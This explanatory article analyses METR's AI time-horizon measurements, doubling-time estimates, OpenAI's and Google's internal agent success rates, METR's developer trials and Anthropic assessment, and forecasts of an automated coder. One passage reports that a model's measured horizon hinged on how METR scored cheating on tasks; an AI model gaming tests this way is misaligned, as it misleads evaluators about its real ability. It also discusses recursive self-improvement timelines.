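Kinniment and colleagues focus on capabilities that matter for AI research and development. They add TH2's longer, more open-ended tasks and a measure called MCI, and they check the robustness of their results. Models reportedly succeed less often on TH2's costlier tasks, at rates closer to those OpenAI finds for its own research work.

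If the week-long tasks reported for GPT-6 Astra correspond to a 50% horizon of 40 hours, that horizon is 2.5 times the lower bound for Claude Mythos Preview. Newsroom America reports that the exponential growth holds for some capabilities, mainly on work that a program can check.

Naam reports a similar estimate by Benjamin Todd, founder of the career-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, who used Anthropic's internal capability index to estimate that the strongest models could do tasks of 30 to 40 hours. The method relies on a rule of thumb that links general test scores to METR's horizons. On the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score, about five points correspond to one doubling of the 80% horizon. A gain of 15 points in a year would therefore mean a doubling every four months.

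This agreement is encouraging, but the estimates are only partly independent. The rule of thumb is based on models that METR had already measured, so it carries over any errors in their horizons. Using it for stronger models also assumes that each doubling beyond the old ceiling takes as many points as the earlier ones did.

The 3.6-month doubling time depends on how well TH2 connects to TH1.1. GPT-5's horizon rose 55% on TH1.1, or 0.63 doublings. Suppose the true doubling time is 3.6 months, or 3.33 doublings a year. If a new suite lengthened only the newest model's horizon by 55%, a forecaster comparing that model with one from a year earlier would calculate a doubling time of 3.0 months. If the suite shortened the horizon by the same factor, the forecaster would calculate 4.4 months. Over six years, the same error would change a seven-month doubling time by less than half a month.

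TH2 could make growth look slower or faster than it is. If its open-ended tasks are harder for AI than their human times suggest, the newest horizons come out shorter and growth looks slower. METR also needed tasks that strong models fail, and selecting for them would have the same effect. Overestimating human times for the longest tasks would make growth look faster. Measuring several models on both suites, as METR did in January, would show which effect is larger.

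### Do the 2026 results support 3.6 months?

One way to test the doubling times METR published in January 2026 is to use them to predict the time horizon of GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September. The table starts from the TH1.1 horizons, after the March correction, of two earlier record-setters, GPT-5.2 (about 6 hours) and Claude Opus 4.6 (12 hours).

| Doubling time | Prediction from GPT-5.2 (December 2025) | Prediction from Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) |
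|---|---|---|
| 196 days | 15 hours | 25 hours |
| 131 days | 25 hours | 37 hours |
| 89 days | 48 hours | 62 hours |
| 3.6 months, for comparison | 32 hours | 45 hours |

If GPT-6 Astra's horizon is about 40 hours, the long-run trend of doubling every 196 days predicted too little from both starting points. The 131-day trend was slightly too slow and the 89-day trend too fast, though 89 days came closest from GPT-5.2 and 131 days came closest from Claude Opus 4.6. A doubling time of about three and a half to four months fits best. In April 2026, Lee assumed a doubling time of six or seven months and projected week-long tasks some time in 2027, which was also too slow if The Information's report is right.

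This is a weak test by itself. The 40-hour figure is rounded, second-hand and from a new task suite, and an interval as wide as Claude Opus 4.6's would include nearly every number in the table. The case for a faster recent pace is stronger because several results support it, including the TH1.1 trend since 2023, the 80% horizon since o3 and the reported horizon on TH2. None of them is precise enough to favor a doubling time of 3.6 months over 4.0.

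Whether the horizon doubles every 3.6 months or every four makes little difference to forecasts of the next year. Starting from 40 hours in September 2026, it would reach 167 hours after about 7.4 months at the faster pace and 8.2 months at the slower one. At the older pace of seven months per doubling, it would take more than 14 months. A return to that older pace would therefore affect a forecast more than a small error in the recent one.

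### Could growth be faster than exponential?

The time horizon grows exponentially if each doubling takes the same time, and faster than exponentially if each doubling takes less time than the one before. Forecasters have reason to expect faster-than-exponential growth if longer tasks need few new skills, because an AI that can do one-month tasks would then already be close to doing two-month ones.

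In their March 2025 paper, Kwa and colleagues fitted three kinds of curve to models released from 2019 to early 2025. METR reports that an exponential fitted much better than a straight line or a hyperbolic curve, which becomes infinite at a fixed date. METR also rejects the logistic curve, which starts like an exponential and later levels off, because it has seen no sign of levelling off and because small differences in the early data would change the predicted maximum enormously.

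That comparison used data that ended before most of the faster growth. METR found in January that a single line through the whole period now fits slightly less well. This could mean that growth is steadily accelerating, or that it sped up once, around 2024, and has been steady since. The two explanations lead to very different forecasts but look almost the same on a chart that covers only two years after the change.

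Early predictions of faster-than-exponential growth were too high. A commenter on an August 2025 post by tdo pointed out that the *AI 2027* curve showed an 80% horizon of four hours by the end of that year. GPT-5's 80% horizon was 25 minutes. Claude Opus 4.5, which had the longest 50% horizon on TH1.0 at the end of 2025, had an 80% horizon of 27 minutes, about a ninth of the predicted value. Claude Mythos Preview came closer a few months later, with an 80% horizon of just over three hours. The miss counts against that curve, but a slower acceleration could still fit the data.

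Suppose the first doubling takes four months and each later one takes 10% less time than the one before. The time needed for *n* doublings is then:

months = 40 × (1 − 0.9^*n*)

The horizon would become infinite after 40 months, because the doubling times shrink towards zero. The table compares this curve with a constant doubling time of four months, starting from a horizon of 12 hours.

| Time elapsed | Constant doubling time | Each doubling 10% faster |
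|---|---|---|
| 12 months | 96 hours | 125 hours |
| 24 months | 768 hours | 4,980 hours |

After one year the curves differ by 30%, far less than the uncertainty in any recent horizon. In the reanalysis, Moss argues more generally that METR's data can't distinguish between such trajectories. After two years the curves differ more than sixfold, but measuring either horizon would require tasks that take people four months or longer. Timing one person on a single 768-hour task would cost at least $38,000 at METR's minimum rate of $50 an hour. The curves become easy to tell apart only at task lengths where METR would have to estimate nearly all the human times.

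## Does a longer horizon mean more independent work in practice?

If the horizon on METR's tasks doubles every four months, the amount of work that companies can hand over to AI may not double at the same pace. Evidence from inside AI companies began to appear in late 2026. OpenAI published how often its researchers' agents succeed at tasks of different lengths, Google released a similar chart, and METR spent 11 weeks studying how much AI speeds up research at Anthropic.

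### Three causes of drift

The horizon can drift away from real work for at least three reasons, and different evidence would reveal each of them.

METR can change what its time horizon measures, without renaming it, by adopting a new task suite or scoring rule. According to eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol's Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules*, one model's horizon could be 11.3 hours or more than 270, depending on how METR treated cheating. A forecaster can detect such a change by comparing an unchanged model's horizon before and after. If GPT-5's horizon jumps when METR switches suites, the new suite caused the jump. The same check works for a scoring rule, because METR can apply the new rule to old attempts.

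Training can also favour what the test rewards. Companies may train on problems that resemble a popular test, or the test's own problems may end up in the training data. OpenAI released SWE-bench Verified, a software repair benchmark, in August 2024 and used it to track and forecast how well AI could program on its own. The company stopped using it in February 2026. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) described the benchmark as "increasingly contaminated" and recommended a different test.

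Someone could check whether training explains part of the rise in the horizon by writing new tasks of the same kind and length as those in METR's suite. Training would be part of the explanation if each new model did better on the old tasks than on the new ones and the difference grew. METR has done a limited version of this check by comparing its public and private tasks. Claude Opus 4.6's horizon fell by 40% without the public tasks, but only a few tasks caused the drop.

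The horizon can also become a worse guide to real work as tasks get longer, because a week-long project may require noticing that the original goal was wrong or agreeing a change with another team, and METR's tasks test neither skill. If this happens, AI would roughly match METR's success curve on a company's one-hour jobs, but do somewhat worse than the curve predicts on its one-day jobs and far worse on its one-week jobs. Checking this requires real tasks with known lengths and outcomes.

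### OpenAI's record of its own research tasks

OpenAI has come closest to publishing such data. It reports that its agents' success rate rose from 23% in March 2026 to 46% in October on tasks it estimates would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on four-to-eight-hour tasks.

In its September report, OpenAI explains that an AI agent classified the tasks researchers had requested and estimated how long each would take a person. OpenAI used these estimates, rather than timing people, to measure difficulty. It kept only the tasks whose outcomes it could determine, which probably favours work that is easy to check, as METR's suite does.

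The September figures also counted a task as a success if a researcher had stepped in to help. The November report describes tasks that agents complete on their own. Naam notes in *The Real World vs the Graphs* that OpenAI updated its method between the two reports, so their figures are not directly comparable.

Success depends heavily on the kind of work. The table combines rates from OpenAI, TechRadar, and a Russian article, *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026). Some categories are broader than others and may overlap.

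| Kind of work at OpenAI | Estimated success rate, 2026 |
|---|---|
| Monitoring training runs | 79% |
| Answering technical questions | 72% |
| Communication | 69% |
| Analysis | 58% |
| Building research infrastructure | 43% |
| Launching training runs | 35% |
| Building environments to train and test models | 29% |
| Writing code to run finished models for users | 25% |

OpenAI warns that some of the improvement since March may come from changes in which tasks researchers delegate. If one in five delegated tasks were monitoring a training run and the rest were writing code to run finished models, agents would succeed 36% of the time at the rates in the table. If monitoring grew to half of the tasks, their success rate would rise to 52% with no improvement in the agents.

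The September report gives some reason to suspect such a shift. Between January and August, researchers' use of agents grew notably for monitoring and technical help, the two kinds of work with the highest success rates. But researchers also delegated more high-level and longer tasks over the same period, which would have lowered the average.

### A success curve from two points

Two success rates are the minimum needed to draw a success curve like METR's. On a logarithmic scale, the middle of the two-to-four-hour range is 2 hours 50 minutes, and the middle of the four-to-eight-hour range is 5 hours 40 minutes. These midpoints are one doubling apart, so the slope per doubling is the difference between the log-odds of the two success rates.

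In October, the success rates of 46% and 35% correspond to log-odds of −0.16 and −0.62, a slope of 0.46 per doubling of task length. The curve crosses 50% about a third of a doubling below 2 hours 50 minutes, at 133 minutes. The 80% horizon is three doublings shorter, at about 16 minutes. The March rates give a steeper slope of 0.69, a 50% horizon of 51 minutes and an 80% horizon of 13 minutes.

The steeper slope in March may be partly noise, as Nguyen and Fithian's results suggest for METR's separate slopes. The lower half of the table therefore uses the average of the two slopes, 0.58, for both months.

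| | March 2026 | October 2026 | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Separate slopes** | | | |
| 50% horizon | 51 min | 133 min | 5 months |
| 80% horizon | 13 min | 16 min | 19 months |
| **One slope for both months** | | | |
| 50% horizon | 37 min | 150 min | 3.5 months |
| 80% horizon | 7 min | 28 min | 3.5 months |

With separate slopes, the four percentages therefore imply that agents have barely improved at reliable work since March, but with a shared slope they imply improvement at almost exactly the 3.6-month pace reported for METR's chart in November.

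These numbers are only illustrative. Both 80% horizons are far below two hours, the shortest task length in the calculation, so they depend on extending a straight line well beyond the data. Two points also can't show whether the relationship is linear. Success rates for tasks under two hours would test most of this, and a fit to every task length that OpenAI tracks should replace the table.

Some requests may also be impossible because they are too vague or because a tool breaks. If one request in ten were impossible, the agents' October success rates on the remaining tasks would be 51% and 39%. With separate slopes, the 80% horizon would then be 26 minutes instead of 16.

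### Naam's case against the chart

Ramez Naam uses the company data to argue that METR's chart, and forecasts that extend it, are badly misleading. He estimates that agents succeed 80% of the time on tasks of about nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. The OpenAI figure is adjusted for vague or impossible requests and tool errors, so it matches the 16 minutes above only by coincidence.

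Naam then estimates the 80% horizons that METR's chart would imply for current models, using a rule of thumb to convert their Epoch Capabilities Index scores. The results are 33 times longer than OpenAI's figure and 41 times longer than Google's. The horizons in the original *AI 2027* scenario are more than 100 times too long. It showed that by late 2026 AI would do software tasks that take people months, and by the end of 2027 tasks that take them more than a year.

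Naam accepts that the forecasters expected some difference, because an expert might need as little as a tenth of METR's human times, but he argues that this can't explain a gap of 33 or 41 times. He also says the gap is widening, because OpenAI's 80% horizon grew far more slowly between June and October than the forecasts predict. Google's data cover only one period, so they can't show a trend.

Naam's article soon reached people who doubt that AI will change the economy quickly. In *The Frontier Is Much More Jagged Than You Think*, Hanania cites it to answer a critic who had used METR's horizons and Epoch's index to argue that very capable AI is close.

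The size of the gap matters less than whether it is growing. A 33-fold gap is about five doublings. If the horizon on real work doubles every four months, as it does on METR's chart, companies will reach today's METR level in 20 months. If it doubles only every 19 months, as the 80% figures with separate slopes suggest, they will take about eight years.

### Different tasks, different agents and perhaps the same trend

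Much of the gap in level could arise because the two measures cover different things. OpenAI estimates how long "a human" would take, which could mean a colleague who already knows the project. If METR's times are ten times as long as such a colleague's, OpenAI's 50% horizon of 133 minutes in October would be about 22 hours on METR's scale. That is a little over half of the roughly 40 hours reported for GPT-6 Astra on TH2 in November 2026. But ten is the upper limit, and with a factor of three, the TH2 figure would still be about six times as long as OpenAI's.

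METR tests one model at a time, while OpenAI's figures cover whichever agents researchers used that month, which may include cheaper or older ones. METR also checks that its tasks can be done from the instructions alone, but nobody checks researchers' requests for this.

The published numbers can partly show whether the trends differ. METR's typical slope of 0.6 gives a predicted success rate for any horizon and task length. The table compares OpenAI's results with predictions based on horizons of 12 hours for March (Claude Opus 4.6, TH1.1) and a second-hand 40 hours for October (GPT-6 Astra, TH2).

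| Month and task length | Predicted from METR's horizon | Reported by OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| March, 2–4 hours | 78% | 23% |
| March, 4–8 hours | 66% | 13% |
| October, 2–4 hours | 91% | 46% |
| October, 4–8 hours | 84% | 35% |

The agents fell far short of the predictions, by about the same amount in both months. In March their odds of success were 12 to 13 times lower than predicted, and in October they were 10 to 12 times lower. On this comparison, agents improved at real work about as fast as they did on METR's chart, but from a much lower level.

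The result depends on which model is used for March. Claude Opus 4.6 had the longest measured horizon at the time, but it is made by Anthropic, and OpenAI's researchers presumably used OpenAI models. With the 6-hour horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.2 (TH1.1) instead, the odds in March were only 6 to 7 times lower than predicted, and the gap then grew by almost one doubling in seven months. That would still be drift, but far less than a comparison of the 80% horizons suggests.

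The table shows no sign that METR's horizon becomes a worse guide as tasks lengthen from two to eight hours. The shortfall was slightly larger for the longer tasks in March and slightly smaller in October. The agents already fall short on tasks of a few hours. OpenAI's rates provide no evidence about week-long projects, where forecasters have most reason to worry.

### How long do agents work without help?

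An agent can succeed at a long task because someone corrected it along the way. In the September data, researchers intervened at least once in over half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks. OpenAI concluded that its agents still need considerable steering, especially on complex tasks.

Agents' total running time has grown much faster than their independence. According to Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad* (2026), each OpenAI researcher ran agents for 5.7 eight-hour workdays per day in October, 11 times the May figure. But a workday of agent time could be one agent working alone for eight hours or 16 agents working for half an hour each. Two thirds of the researchers ran at least four agents at once at peak times, so much of the total comes from running agents in parallel.

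Data on individual stretches of work are rarer. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice*, from February 2026, looked at how long its coding product Claude Code works before it stops or the user interrupts. The typical stretch lasted about 45 seconds. Among the longest 0.1%, the duration rose from under 25 minutes in October 2025 to over 45 minutes in January 2026. These figures measure how long the agent worked, not how long a human would take to do the same work. They also reflect what users ask for and how much they trust the product, so short stretches don't prove that the model couldn't continue.

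In September, OpenAI announced that it had an automated research intern, a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. On the October curve with its own slope, agents would complete a task that takes three working days about 17% of the time. The claim and the low rate can both be true, because a system can complete some tasks of this length without usually succeeding at them.

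People also still supplied most of the ideas. Infobae reports that OpenAI's researchers credited people with every central idea behind GPT-6 Astra. For GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November, the researchers who work on the first stage of training said they developed some ideas in conversation with Codex, the company's coding agent. Others complained that agents lack research taste and produce sloppy work that people have to review closely.

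Researchers value the agents highly even when the agents don't work alone. In a small internal poll, 27 of 28 preferred the newest internal model to a 2024 model plus help from a mid-career engineer.

METR has tested agents working alone on a research task with a clear score. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes the test, which used the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. METR estimated that people spend about 16 hours, or roughly $2,500, on each 1% gain in speed. It then gave six models the best existing entry from March 2026 and up to $10,000 each to improve it.

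The apparent gains from GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 turned out to be noise. GPT-5.5 gained about 1% and Claude Opus 4.8 about 1.5%. At the human rate, those gains would take 16 and 24 hours of work, about what METR's chart would suggest for mid-2026 models.

The contest's maintainer thought about 70% of the agents' ideas could in principle go into the project, though many weren't very original. The contest also has an exact goal and an automatic score, so the result supports using the horizon as a guide only to this kind of research.

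### METR's trials with software developers

METR has also measured how AI affects the speed of real programming work. In a 2025 trial, *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, 16 developers did 246 tasks on projects they had worked on for about five years on average. METR decided at random whether they could use AI for each task. When they could, they mostly used Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet.

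The developers took 19% longer when they could use AI. They had expected it to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards believed it had cut it by 20%.

The 19% slowdown doesn't contradict METR's horizon for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which was about an hour on TH1.0. A model with that horizon can still slow down experts who know the code well. The developers' tasks took about two hours on average, and with a one-hour horizon and METR's typical slope, a model completes about 35% of two-hour tasks. If developers had to do the whole task themselves after a failed attempt, the slowdown implies that they spent about 65 minutes per task instructing the AI and checking its work.

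METR began a second trial in August 2025 with newer tools. In February 2026 it reported that returning developers took an estimated 18% less time with AI, and newly recruited developers an estimated 4% less. Both confidence intervals included zero effect.

METR didn't trust these results and decided to change the trial's design, because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Between 30% and 50% of developers said they had held back some tasks from the trial in case they had to do them without AI. Those were probably the tasks where AI would have helped most, so the trial likely underestimated the speedup.

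The results of the two trials changed from a slowdown to a probable speedup as models improved, which is the direction the horizon predicts. They can't show whether a doubling of the horizon brings a particular gain in speed. As the tools become more useful, it also becomes harder to find people willing to work without them for comparison.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

METR's largest study of AI in practice covered all of Anthropic. From 12 August to 29 October 2026, METR staff had access to the company's internal data and interviewed its employees to find out how much AI was speeding up AI research.

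METR concluded that Anthropic's models had improved about 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as between March 2024 and October 2025. Infobae gives a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8, while the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, gives roughly 1.3 to 3.

METR attributed about 80% of the acceleration to the use of AI in research. If that share applies to the 0.9 increase in pace, AI alone would have raised the pace to about 1.7 times its earlier level. Others think AI's share is less certain. Naam cites an analysis by the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, in which faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of the acceleration. He adds that Anthropic spent part of this period catching up with its competitors.

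The estimate of the pace comes from an index of test scores, which mostly measures progress on well-defined tasks. METR found no highly significant research contribution that AI had made entirely by itself. These findings are compatible because a researcher who has agents write the code for ten experiments and monitor them overnight can learn much faster while still choosing the experiments and interpreting the results. Anthropic's own figures are consistent with this. In August, Claude led 26% of the company's AI research work, meaning it could do most of a task from a high-level request while a person supervised. None of the tasks in that measure ran without supervision.

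Mowshowitz points out that the acceleration is hard to see in public models alone but clear when Anthropic's unreleased models are included. METR's public chart might therefore show a steady doubling time while progress inside a company speeds up. A forecaster predicting METR's published figures should give the Anthropic result less weight than one estimating what the company can do.

Readers can't check much of the evidence. Anthropic had the right to redact confidential information from the report, and it redacted many of the findings that METR considered most informative, including the analysis of what might slow progress down. METR acknowledged that the public has to rely on its judgement more than is ideal. It also said that much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organizations were very uncertain how to combine it.

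Readers with similar views of AI's potential reacted differently. Mowshowitz concluded that full recursive self-improvement, in which AI speeds up the development of its own successors, might be less than a year away on a naive extrapolation. Cotra, who works at METR, thought Anthropic had apparently already crossed the "dramatic acceleration" threshold in its own safety policy. According to Mowshowitz, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speedup of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year.

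### From a horizon to a date for automated coding

The AI Futures Project uses METR's chart to forecast when an AI company will have an automated coder. It defines this as AI so capable that the company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for programming. The forecast depends mainly on the current 80% horizon, the horizon an automated coder would need, and the time each doubling takes. The group also allows for doublings to get faster, partly because better AI speeds up the research that produces the next models.

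The horizon required for an automated coder is a judgement, since no one has seen such a system. In April 2026 the group cut it from three years (about 6,000 working hours) to one (about 2,000). The table starts from the early Claude Mythos Preview's 80% horizon of 3 hours 6 minutes (TH1.1, May 2026). One column assumes every doubling takes four months, and the other assumes each doubling after the first takes 10% less time than the one before.

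| Required 80% horizon | Constant doubling time | Each doubling 10% faster |
|---|---|---|
| Three years | 44 months | 27 months |
| One year | 37 months | 25 months |

Cutting the requirement from three years to one brings the date forward by only six or seven months if the doubling time is constant, and by about two months if doublings get faster. The doubling time has a larger effect. In the same April update, the group shortened its estimate of the current doubling time from 5.5 months to between 4 and 4.5. Over roughly ten doublings, a change from 5.5 months to 4 brings the date forward by 15 months.

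Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the group, moved his median date for an automated coder from late 2029 to mid-2028 in that update. The simple calculation in the bottom right cell gives nearly the same date, May 2028, which is 25 months after Claude Mythos Preview's release in April 2026. With constant doublings, the one-year requirement would give May 2029. The group's full model also includes factors such as limits on how fast computing power and research staff can grow.

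Naam's 33-fold gap doesn't automatically delay these dates. The group requires a one-year horizon on METR's scale, and it chose one that long partly because it knew that METR's tasks are tidier than real work. If the gap stays 33-fold, a one-year horizon on METR's tasks corresponds to about 61 hours of work at OpenAI, or a week and a half. The old three-year requirement corresponds to a little over a month.

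Accepting the forecast means believing that AI could replace a company's programmers once it can complete four out of five projects that are a week and a half long. Many such projects depend on one another, and an engineer also has to decide which ones are worth doing. Those who find a week and a half too short should raise the requirement. Raising it back to three years delays the forecast by about six months if progress stays steady.

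A widening gap would be a bigger problem for forecasts. If it grew from 33-fold to 130-fold by the time METR's chart reached one year, that horizon would correspond to only 15 hours of OpenAI's work, instead of the 61 hours implied by a constant gap. AI would then need two more doublings to reach 61 hours, and each would take longer than a doubling on METR's chart.
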